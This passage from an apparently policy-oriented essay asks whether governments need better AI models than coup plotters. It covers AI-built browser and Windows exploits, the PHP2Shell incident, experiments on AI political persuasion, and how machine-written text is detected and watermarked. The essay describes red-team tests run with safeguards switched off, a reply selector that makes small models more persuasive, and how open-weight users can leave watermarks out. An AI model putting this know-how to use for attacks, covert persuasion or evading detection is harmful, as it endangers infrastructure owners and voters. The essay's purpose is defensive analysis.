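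They also used 21 fixes to the core of Windows. Microsoft keeps that source code private, so the models had to work from the finished program, which is much harder to read. An exploit counted if it gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Anthropic switched off its safeguards for the tests. The public model Opus 4.8 and the restricted Mythos Preview did as follows:

| Result | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
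|---|---|---|
| Firefox flaws located, of 18 | 11 | 14 |
| Firefox exploits built | 2 | 8 |
| Windows flaws located, of 21 | 15 | 18 |
| Windows exploits built | 0 | 8 |

The two models were similarly good at locating a flaw, but Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting it. In June, an attacker without access to Mythos Preview would therefore usually have failed to exploit the flaw. That protection didn't last long, because GLM-5.3 had almost caught up at building exploits by September.

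Mythos Preview built its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. These fixes reached users a median of 19 days after they were published. The Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview found 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one rated "unlikely". An office that postpones low-rated updates is relying on an estimate of what human attackers can do.

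GLM-5.3's six successes out of six can't be compared directly with Mythos Preview's 8 out of 18, because the tests measured different things. GLM-5.3 had an easier task in one respect, since it could choose among all the waiting fixes and needed only one usable fix, while Anthropic's models had to attempt each flaw they were given. But Epoch AI required an attack on the complete browser, which is harder than attacking the engine without the protections around it, as in Anthropic's test.

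### More fixes, more openings

In April, Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws that Mozilla had found with an early version of Mythos Preview. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Antipov reports that Mozilla published more than seven times as many security fixes between February and late October as in the same period of 2025. Each published fix also gives attackers another flaw to try to exploit until the fix reaches users. Mozilla has seen signs that GLM-5.3 can exploit some of the flaws that stronger models found, so an attacker can benefit from a frontier model's discoveries without having the model.

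A rough calculation shows how much the number of fixes matters. Suppose n fixes are public but haven't shipped, and a model can exploit each with probability p. If the fixes are independent of each other, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In Anthropic's Firefox test, the older Opus 4.6 built one exploit from the 18 fixes and Mythos Preview built eight, so we can use p = 1/18 for a weak model and 8/18 for a strong one. With four fixes waiting, the strong model has a 90% chance of at least one exploit and the weak model 20%. With 28 fixes waiting, seven times as many, the weak model's chance rises to 80%, even though its chance of exploiting any single fix is unchanged.

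Real fixes aren't independent or equally easy, and an exploit for the engine is only part of an attack on the browser, so the percentages shouldn't be taken literally. The calculation also gives a target for release schedules. The number of fixes waiting is the number published per day multiplied by the days each one waits. If Mozilla publishes fixes seven times as fast, the wait has to fall to a seventh, from 19 days to less than three, to keep that number the same.

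Mozilla still has good reason to look for flaws, because each one it removes is gone for good once users update, while the danger from the published fix is temporary. But as long as the search turns up many flaws, slow delivery of fixes reduces the benefit to defenders.

Attackers have begun to work this way too. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that Google found an AI framework designed to analyze fixes and produce exploits from them. The framework was on an attacker's server and also launched the attacks automatically, according to *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026). *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) reports that another attacker, working alone with a cheap open-weight model, broke into 395 organizations through flaws in print-management software, starting within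 days of their disclosure.

### Which remedies need a better model

Releasing updates faster takes staff, reliable testing and automatic delivery, but not a better model than the attacker's. *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151* (Meehan, 2026) announced Mozilla's plan for small weekly updates, and *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (Mozilla, 2026) added a major release every two weeks from September 1. Epoch AI's attacks worked despite both changes. If a fix waits seven days for release and the attacker needs two days to build an exploit, the attacker has five days to use it. With two releases a week, the wait would be three and a half days, leaving the attacker a day and a half.

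Lilly (2026) reported in July, in *Record AI Bug Fixes Push Google To Twice-Weekly Chrome Updates*, that Google was moving Chrome to two updates a week, although Ament and colleagues still described its updates as weekly in October. Fixes still take time to reach users. Browser makers need several days to test an update, since a faulty one could break the browser for millions of people, and many users put off restarting. Google is developing a way to apply fixes without disturbing open tabs, which should help with the restart delay.

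Mozilla can also reveal less about a flaw before users have the fix. It keeps reports of fixed security flaws private until most users have updated, according to *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026). It has gone back to withholding the tests that accompany a fix, because a test can reveal how the flaw works. Epoch AI recommends keeping the fix itself private until it is ready to ship.

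Keeping flaws secret doesn't require defenders to have a better model either, but it protects them less as attackers' models improve. Anthropic's results on Windows show that a strong model can work from the compiled program once the update is out. Epoch AI hasn't tested open-weight models on this. Even a hint may be enough for an AI to find a flaw. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the programmer Anil Madhavapeddy, whose AI agents found one from only a rough idea of what it was. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), Madhavapeddy concludes that open-source projects can rely less on keeping flaws confidential and need to release fixes faster.

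A third remedy is to publish fixes at different times for flaws that an attacker could combine. Taking over Firefox usually requires at least one flaw in the part that displays web pages and another in the barrier around it. Antipov reports that Mozilla plans to stagger fixes for these two layers but hasn't set a date. An attacker who reads the fixes for one layer would then still need a flaw in the other.

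Staggered fixes work only if the attacker can't find the other half alone, and GLM-5.3 found it alone in the latest versions of Firefox. The fixes therefore depend on defenders having already found and repaired the flaws that a lagging model could find, and a better model gives defenders an advantage in this if they use it early enough. The same is true of Mozilla's checks of new code before release. Xiao and colleagues suggest a more lasting remedy, which is to rewrite critical parts in programming languages such as Rust that prevent whole classes of mistakes. That would help defenders whichever side had the better model, but rewriting a browser takes much longer than shipping an update.

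A ministry can do little about Mozilla's schedule, but it can make sure that its staff install the update and restart their browsers promptly, which requires no AI. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating an organization's computers, typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of the machines and doesn't force a restart until the eleventh day. According to KIberblick, Epoch AI's researchers worry most about routers and phones, where updates often take weeks or months.

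## One flaw in most of the web

Firefox downloads its own updates, so Mozilla can repair most copies within days. But each server's owner or hosting company has to install any fix to PHP, a programming language that servers use to build web pages. About 70% of the world's websites run on PHP, according to CBS News' *What to know about the PHP bug*.

On October 21, 2026, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two related flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell. Under certain conditions, either flaw let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in. PHP2Shell became the best-known case of "Black October", a month of critical flaws that researchers had found with AI. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether that month was an emergency or an overreaction.

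### An old weakness

PHP limits how much memory a request can use, and one of the flaws arises when a request reaches that limit at the wrong moment. Researchers had come close to finding it before. *php2shell*, an account by Calif, the security firm that built the first working attack, begins in 2004, when the researcher Stefan Esser found a serious flaw involving the same limit. In 2020 somebody reported a related bug that looked harmless.

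In 2024 a developer at the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that funds PHP's development, noticed the first signs of the flaw while fixing something else. Developers suspected an attack was possible, but nobody could show how, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Every fix they considered had a drawback, such as forcing changes to many third-party add-ons. The security team, which made decisions by consensus, couldn't agree, and it stopped and restarted the work over several months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

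Earlier in 2026, the Foundation had helped scan PHP with Claude Mythos, but apparently didn't learn that the weakness could be exploited. According to Krazit's *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (2026), Calif began its own audit on July 30 through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI program that gives open-source projects access to restricted hacking models. Calif didn't expect to find anything critical, because the AI laboratories had already examined PHP thoroughly. But its researchers asked questions based on Esser's old findings, and within days they had a working attack on WordPress, the popular website software. They reported the problem on August 11, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day.

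So a frontier model was apparently not enough until someone directed it to the right part of the program. This is a mixed result for defenders, because Esser's findings and the 2020 report are public, and a usurper could give them to an open-weight model too. Nobody seems to have tested whether GLM-5.3 could have built the attack from those clues.

### Ten weeks of repair and one day of leaks

Calif needed days to find an attack, but the repair took ten weeks. The flaws were in the parts of PHP that handle memory and errors, which nearly every request uses, so a careless repair could have broken many websites. New ways to exploit the weakness also came from the security firm Wiz on August 24 and from OpenAI on September 18.

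AI had also given the small security team more to read. From July 1 to mid-October, the team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps the team check and group reports, but people make every decision and work on every patch.

GLM-5.3 was public for nearly eight of the ten weeks, so the defenders were relying more on secrecy, and perhaps on the difficulty of the attack, than on having a better model.

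The secrecy failed on October 20. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the flaws' catalog numbers began circulating online at about 15:00 UTC, without technical details but with an exaggerated severity score. The Foundation moved the fix's release up from October 22 to October 21. It didn't release the fix immediately because the distributors that package PHP weren't ready, and many users would have had no easy way to update.

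About five hours after the first leak, Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working against real targets. Calif deleted the video, but copies spread, and the Foundation believes they helped others develop exploits. Early the next morning, the software supplier Chainguard, which had received the fix in advance, published it before the agreed time (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). This created a patch gap of several hours for everyone else.

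### What attackers achieved

Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaw on one of its decoy servers on October 17, four days before the release, according to a statement in Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026). Amazon doesn't know whether the attempt would have worked on a real system, or how the attacker learned of the flaw. The attacker may have stolen the details or found the flaw independently. If the attacker found it independently, the defenders lost their head start on this flaw before they had used it.

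Using a small set of decoys, the security firm OffSeq saw its first suspicious request about 16 hours before the fix was released, and requests from nine addresses in 48 hours (*PHP2Shell in the wild*, 2026). Activity grew sharply after the release, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). By October 22, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts.

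Accounts from that day conflict. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reports that analysts were seeing large-scale exploitation. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful attempt. The analysts were probably counting attempts, which take attackers almost no effort, so even millions of them show only that many people were interested.

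The first good evidence that the attack had succeeded came from Adel Karimi, who works on security at the AI company Perplexity. In a report dated October 24, he recorded an attacker running commands on a decoy server with an unpatched version of PHP. By October 29, the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks (Greig, 2026, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*). GreyNoise watches the internet largely through decoys, so some or all of the six may also have been on decoys. These cases show that the attack worked outside the laboratory, but the attackers got nothing of value from them.

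Two reports describe real victims with government connections. On October 25 the security company Dream found traces of what it describes as a Chinese campaign. The attackers had taken full control of 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, according to Dream Research's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026). The servers ran one vendor's firewall software. PHP2Shell gave the attackers only limited control, so they combined it with a second flaw, in Linux. They then concentrated on three servers at an organization linked to the US government, stole login credentials and gained lasting access to its internal directory of accounts.

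The details vary between reports. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, counts 24 firewalls, and Arghire (2026), in *China-Linked Hackers Exploit PHP2Shell to Root Firewalls*, counts two servers at the government-linked organization. Dream didn't name the vendor, but Fadilpašić (2026), in *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers*, reports that the targets seem to have been Palo Alto Networks firewalls with outdated software. Dream sells security products and is the main source of information about the campaign, so its account deserves some caution.

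The other victim was a European government body. Attackers accessed its password hashes (scrambled copies of passwords) and the secrets used for its second login step, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026). Updating PHP fixes the flaw but doesn't cancel stolen credentials, so the attackers may be able to return until the body replaces those credentials.

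Both reports mention signs that the attackers used AI. Dream found Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on the attackers' machines, along with an AI-powered attack platform. This doesn't show which model did which part of the work, or whether the attackers could have managed without one. The attackers had also written about 40 scripts of their own and fitted the attack to particular versions of the firewall, which suggests a skilled team. The campaign is therefore evidence of what a strong attacker can do with such a flaw, but little evidence of whether a dozen dismissed officers with an open-weight model could do the same. Such access would still be very useful to the officers, because a directory of accounts can reveal where people work and what they are allowed to open.

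### The servers without the fix

By the afternoon of October 21, the defenders with the best models had finished their work. Millions of other people still had to install an update. Most of them had no such models and didn't need them for this. Many spent the day finding out whether they used PHP, where to get the update, and how to tell whether it had worked, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Updating WordPress didn't help because the flaws were in PHP itself, as Cross (2026) notes in *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities*.

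Greig reports a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, about 15%, used versions that PHP's developers no longer support, and only 85,000 had the newest release available before the emergency. Many servers presumably don't reveal their version, so both version counts may be too low. OffSeq mentions that the fix has been adapted for three of the unsupported versions, but an owner who hasn't updated PHP for years is unlikely to look for it. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch.

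Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call the owners of such systems "trailing-edge organizations". They use old software, have few security staff and install fixes late, and they usually spend more on security only after someone has broken in. In a UK government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% had adopted two-factor login.

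Murphy and Stone think this neglect used to make some economic sense. There were far more vulnerable organizations than skilled attackers, so a small firm could reasonably hope that nobody would attack it. AI makes each additional attack cheaper, so small firms can rely less on being overlooked. It also lets attackers build exploits sooner, so even an organization that adopts today's good practice may be too slow.

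A defender who doesn't invest never reaches defensive saturation, however good the models at Anthropic or OpenAI become. Murphy and Stone's survey covers businesses, and a government may do better. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gave federal agencies until October 29 to install the PHP fix, eight days after its release (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*). A district election office with one part-time technician probably has more in common with the surveyed businesses than with a federal agency.

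Owners who updated promptly had to update again in November. Two days after the October release, someone disclosed another flaw that could let attackers run commands, and PHP's developers took almost four weeks to fix it (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). The November 19 release fixed seven critical flaws, including one caused by the incomplete original fix for PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

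### Switching off the website

Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on October 21 to protect them until they could install the fix. The Dutch national cybersecurity center took down its own site, according to Cross, and some Japanese banks also went offline. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the outages are not evidence of break-ins. There seems to be no public estimate of what these self-imposed outages cost in total.

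For a single owner, the choice comes down to a simple comparison. Let p be the chance of a break-in if the site stays up, L the damage a break-in would do, and C the cost of being offline until the fix is in. Ignoring everything else, the owner should switch the site off if

p × L > C

Suppose a day offline costs a ministry $50,000 and a break-in would cost it $10 million. Going offline is then worthwhile if the chance of a break-in is above 0.5%. A video of a working attack was circulating, so a careful official could easily have put the chance higher.

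During an attempted coup, C might be enormous. If an electoral commission's website is offline on the night of a close election, citizens can't check the count, and the officers' claim to have won is harder to refute. If the ministries' sites are offline too, the government loses one of its ways of telling officials and soldiers who is in charge. Leaving the sites up is also dangerous, because an intruder who changes the published results might do more harm than an outage. The officers would benefit from a shutdown without attacking anything or using an AI model. They would need only an emergency at the right moment, and a false rumor of one might be enough to keep the sites down for a few hours.

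A government can make this choice easier by deciding in advance which services must stay up, and by keeping copies of essential pages, such as election results, on servers that don't run PHP. Radio and television still work when a website is down.

### Emergency or overreaction

On October 30, the journalist Zack Whittaker (2026) concluded in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that defenders had largely averted a wave of break-ins. He had expected mass hacking, and he credits the secret effort to get the fix to the largest hosting companies before attackers knew the details. One large host, DreamHost, had updated its entire network by October 22. The Foundation confirms that researchers had taken over a server with default settings, and Wiz knew of private exploits that worked against a variety of targets. Whittaker also thinks that defenders were lucky, because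 the flaws were hard to exploit.

Lucas Luitjes, a freelance developer and security worker, thinks the warnings were exaggerated. *I want my Wednesday back* (Luitjes, 2026) agrees that the flaws were critical and that owners should patch quickly, but objects to security vendors suggesting that everyone had only minutes to do it. An attacker has to fit the attack to the exact software on each server, and a busy site's normal traffic interferes. Luitjes wrote on October 23, before Karimi's evidence, and admits to not being an exploit developer. A day earlier, Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, had called the flaws "more complicated than expected to exploit".

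For ordinary websites, the difficulty of the attack probably explains the lack of a wave of break-ins better than fast patching does. If patching had been the main protection, the many servers that never got the fix should have suffered such a wave, but successful attacks remained limited and WordPress sites were largely unaffected, according to OffSeq. Some break-ins may still be undiscovered, but a wave large enough to justify the most alarming warnings would be hard to miss. The events of October fit Lambert's distinction between expensive turbulence and the failure of public infrastructure.

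The emergency was real for firewalls because many of them run identical software, so an attacker who has adapted an attack to one can use it on every other one running the same version. Ordinary websites differ too much for that, and the labor of adapting the attack to each site has protected their owners. Luitjes expects people and AI agents to find ways to reduce that labor. If an open-weight model can eventually adapt attacks cheaply, small and neglected websites will lose much of this protection, whichever models the defenders have.

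## Political persuasion by small and large models

A usurper also needs people to cooperate, or at least not to resist. The dismissed officers might want voters to believe that the election was rigged, or soldiers to believe that the new government will cut their pensions. They can use a downloaded model to argue for either claim in thousands of private conversations at once. Having a better model helps the government here only to the extent that better models are more persuasive.

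The largest experiments on this question took place in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with paid volunteers about 707 political positions. The three experiments had 76,977 participants, but many people took part more than once, and the final version of the paper puts the number of different people at 42,357.

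Each participant rated their agreement with statements about one issue on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and then rated the statements again. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still get paid, but on average they stayed for seven, or about nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect, measured as the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, averaged 9.4 points across all the settings.

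### How much the model matters

The largest models took tens of thousands of times as much computing to train as the smallest. Across all of them, persuasiveness rose by 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in computing:

gain = 1.59 × log₁₀(C₂ / C₁)

where C₁ and C₂ are the computing that went into the two models. The frontier models of the time had an effect of about 10.6 points, so ten times the computing would make a model about 15% more persuasive.

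Size clearly predicted persuasiveness among open-weight models that the researchers had given identical conversation training, but barely did so among models that companies had trained for conversation. The reason is that persuasiveness also depends on post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned from a large body of text. The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8, although the two were the same size and differed only in their post-training. The March version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, which were probably much larger. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), with 19,145 participants and seven models, likewise found differences between frontier models, and the ranking was similar for immigration and the minimum wage.

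Companies keep their post-training methods secret, so a usurper may have to wait for open-weight developers to find similar ones. But some gains require only an instruction to the model. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to concentrate on facts and evidence, its persuasive effect rose from 8.3 points to 10.6. By the formula above, the same gain from size alone would take more than 25 times as much computing. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points, surprisingly little given the worry about personalized propaganda.

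### A small model trained to persuade

The researchers also tried to make Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough for a laptop, more persuasive. Training it to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations didn't help noticeably. What worked was a second model that had learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, Llama wrote 12 replies and the second model picked one. These are the results from that experiment:

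| Model | Weights | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | open | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with selected replies | open | about 9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | open | 8.1 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | closed | 8.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | closed | 11.4 |

Hackenburg said in a University of Oxford statement that fine-tuning can make very small, widely available models as persuasive as massive proprietary ones. The fine-tuned small model was as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, but it was still more than two points behind GPT-4.5.

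It also used a closed model, a version of GPT-4o customized through OpenAI's service, to pick its replies. OpenAI could refuse that service to the officers. They could build a similar selector from an open-weight model, but they would need thousands of conversations with real people to train it, and Hackenburg and colleagues don't publish theirs, for privacy reasons.

The officers probably wouldn't need a selector. Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger open-weight model with no special training in persuasion, came within half a point of GPT-4o in this experiment and slightly beat it in an earlier one. Today's open-weight models are far more capable than either model.

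The side with the weaker model can also close the remaining gap by holding more conversations. If effects add up across people, a model that moves each listener by 9 points can match one that moves each by 11.4 points with about 27% more conversations. A lagging model is therefore good enough for this task, provided that the usurper can find enough listeners.

Later experiments suggest that much of AI's advantage over human campaigners doesn't require the best model either. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared frontier models with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win bonuses, but the models still beat them by 4.6 points. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words almost at once. When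 the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it lost its advantage over debaters who had since been coached. Open-weight models also write long replies quickly, so they should have much of the same advantage, although these experiments used only closed models.

### False claims and fading effects

Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 claims that the models had made in the first set of experiments. It rated 81% of them accurate, and professional fact-checkers who examined a sample mostly agreed with its ratings. The more persuasive settings tended to be less accurate. When the March GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts and evidence, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved people by 15.9 points, and moved those who had disagreed at the start by 26.1 points.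 In those conversations the models made 22.5 checkable claims on average, and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% across all settings.

The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model pushed to supply many facts probably runs out of true ones. So on ordinary policy questions, a government may lose little persuasive power by telling the truth. But it has to check what its model says, because a ministry whose chatbot gets several facts wrong per conversation will soon lose people's trust, whereas the officers risk less because they work under false names.

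Most of the effect faded within a month, when participants who had talked to GPT-4o still showed between 36% and 42% of the original change. In one comparison, the effect of a conversation fell from 8.8 points to 3.2, while that of a 200-word message from the same model fell from 6.1 to 3.0, leaving the conversation with hardly any advantage. A usurper preparing for an election next month might do just as well with leaflets, which don't need AI. Conversations would be more useful in a crisis that lasts a few days.

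### Persuading people who aren't paid to listen

In these experiments, the researchers paid people to talk with the model. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, note that most research on AI persuasion measures attitudes after participants have been required to see the message. In real politics, most people ignore a stranger who wants to argue about tax policy. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves describe people's attention as a critical bottleneck.

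The best evidence for this objection is a field experiment with 3,160 people, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026). Some participants used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. So the large effects in survey experiments are real, but they mostly disappear when users choose the topic.

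One percentage point could still decide a close election. But to gain it, the officers would have to control a chatbot that people already use every day, and a downloaded model doesn't come with users. A president trying to stay in power illegally might be able to pressure a company that has them. Between 8% and 40% of American adults, depending on the survey, have used AI for information about elections, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). Kalla's chatbot tried to persuade users only when the subject came up. A more aggressive one might have a larger effect, or might drive its users away.

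Campaigns that start without an audience do badly. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns that used AI to exchange text messages with voters before the 2026 US midterm elections. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that in one of these campaigns, only 1.7% of the voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. If the officers texted a million people and got the same response, they would receive 17,000 replies. If every reply led to a conversation as effective as Kalla's open conversation, about 3,600 people would change their answer to a policy question. If only the conversations that lasted an hour or more had that effect, the number would be between about 360 and 710. These figures are probably too high, since people change their vote less easily than their opinion on a policy, and some of the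 effect would fade before election day.

Persuading voters with AI is also expensive. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites an estimate that persuading one voter with AI costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. At those prices, 100,000 voters would cost the officers $4.8 million to $7.5 million. The savings are modest because a better or cheaper model doesn't make people pay attention.

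Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the midterms, about 90% of it on the Republican side, and the Republicans then did worse than the polls had predicted. But advertisements differ from conversations, and too many other things influence an election for the result to show that the advertisements failed. Tadepalli also notes that the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject reached hardly any real people. Those operations began with models much older than today's, although better writing alone wouldn't have gained them an audience.

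There is also good evidence that AI can change what people do, at least once they are listening. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on political behavior, so participants were not just changing their survey answers to please the researchers. AI can shift votes too, though less easily than policy views. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe an experiment during the 2024 US presidential campaign in which a chatbot favoring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her in about six minutes, roughly four times the effect of a typical political advertisement.

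The problem of attention remains, and Kalla's experiment seems the better guide to mass politics. It is a weaker guide to small audiences that are already paying attention. The officers may care less about a million voters than about 200 soldiers in one barracks, who read every message in their unit's group chat and have a strong interest in what happens next. But those soldiers risk prison if they choose the wrong side, and nobody has tested whether a chatbot can persuade people with that much at stake.

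### Answering in kind

Defenders can use models to persuade people too. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) showed that a conversation with a model can lastingly weaken a person's belief in a conspiracy theory. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models and also tested whether a model could strengthen such beliefs. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it.

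The models could weaken belief in conspiracy theories, as in 2024, but could also strengthen it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants trusted AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy. Some results favor defenders. Arguing against a theory produced more large changes of mind than arguing for it, and a later correction reversed the effect of arguing for it. Participants also wrote much better mock social media posts after hearing the case against the theory, while the case for it made little difference.

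Two safeguards also worked. An instruction to use only accurate information made the models much worse at promoting conspiracies, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Neither would stop the officers, who write their own instructions and can choose an open-weight model that doesn't refuse. A lagging model without safeguards is therefore more useful to the officers for this purpose than a frontier model that has them.

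The harder problem for defenders is reaching the people who heard the false claim. Let r be the share of those people who also go through a corrective conversation, and c the share of the claim's effect that the conversation removes. The share of the effect that remains is

1 − r × c

In the experiments, c was close to 1, and r was high because the researchers delivered the correction themselves. If only 1.7% of people respond, as with the campaign texts, even a perfect correction leaves 98.3% of the effect in place. Improving the government's model can raise c a little but has almost no effect on r.

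There are several reasons to expect a low r. A false claim can fit in one sentence that people pass on to their friends, while a corrective conversation takes several minutes of one person's time. People who believe the claim have little reason to ask for a correction, and those who distrust the government may refuse to talk to its chatbot. The correction also starts later, because somebody must first notice the claim and establish the facts. If the officers spread a rumor on the night of the count, they may only need people to believe it until morning.

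A government can also reach people through television, radio and officials the public already knows. A short message persuades less than a conversation at first but about as well after a month, so a government with a large audience doesn't need a chatbot to talk to everyone. Citizens may reasonably object to a government that uses AI to change their opinions, so independent broadcasters and civic groups are often better placed to do the persuading.

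Defenders can also act before a false claim appears. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a little education about AI helps people resist being persuaded by it. Schools and broadcasters can provide that education months before an election, without knowing which false claims will come or needing a better model than the usurper's.

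## Spotting machine-written text and fake accounts

A platform doesn't need to rebut the posts from the officers' chatbots if it can recognize and remove them. It can check the text for signs that a machine wrote it, or the account for signs that its owner is pretending to be someone else. Checking the text became very reliable for long texts in 2026, but it remains much weaker for short posts, which are mostly what the officers would write.

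### How detectors and watermarks work

Some detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model, since models tend to choose more predictable words than people do. Others, such as the commercial detector Pangram, are trained on many examples of human and machine writing. Both kinds give a text a score, and someone has to choose the cutoff above which it counts as machine-written. A lower cutoff catches more machine text but wrongly flags more human writing.

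A watermark is a pattern the developer adds on purpose. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a model describing cold weather, which could continue equally well with "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number determines which word the model uses, but with a watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine it. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can check how many of the choices agree with it, and over a long passage the agreement becomes too strong to be chance. A short post contains too few choices for this to work well.

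The European Union's AI Act has required providers to mark machine-made content since August 2, 2026. By then, about 190 organizations had signed a voluntary code on how to do it. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) argues that outsiders can't check most of what companies promise about their watermarks.

Even a perfect watermark wouldn't stop the officers from producing unmarked text. A provider adds the watermark on its own computers as the model picks each word. People who download a model run that step themselves and can leave the watermark out, as *OpenMarkX* (2025) explains. A developer can instead train the pattern into the parameters before releasing them, but further training weakens it. In tests reported in *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a new method of this kind still identified 60% to 66% of texts after 1,000 steps of ordinary further training, while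 an older method identified fewer than 20%. The developer also has to choose to add a watermark, and nobody can add one to copies already downloaded.

Anthropic's key recognizes only Claude's text. A missing watermark is therefore no evidence that a person wrote something.

### A ceiling on detection

Without a watermark, a detector depends on differences between machine and human text. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved a limit that applies to every possible detector.

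One of the two quantities in the limit is total variation distance (TV), which measures how much machine text differs from human text. A machine's post and a person's post may have different chances of falling in a given set of texts, such as all posts containing a semicolon. TV is the largest such difference across all possible sets. It is 0 if machines and people write exactly alike, and 1 if no text could come from both.

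AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures the detector. It is the chance that the detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human text. Guessing earns 0.5 and a perfect detector earns 1. The theorem is

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The proof starts from a simpler limit. The share of machine text that a detector catches can exceed the share of human text it wrongly flags by at most TV. Averaging this limit over all rates of false flags, from 0 to 1, gives the formula. The simpler limit is often more useful, because a platform can tolerate only a few false flags:

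| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most machine text a detector can catch while wrongly flagging 1% of human text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

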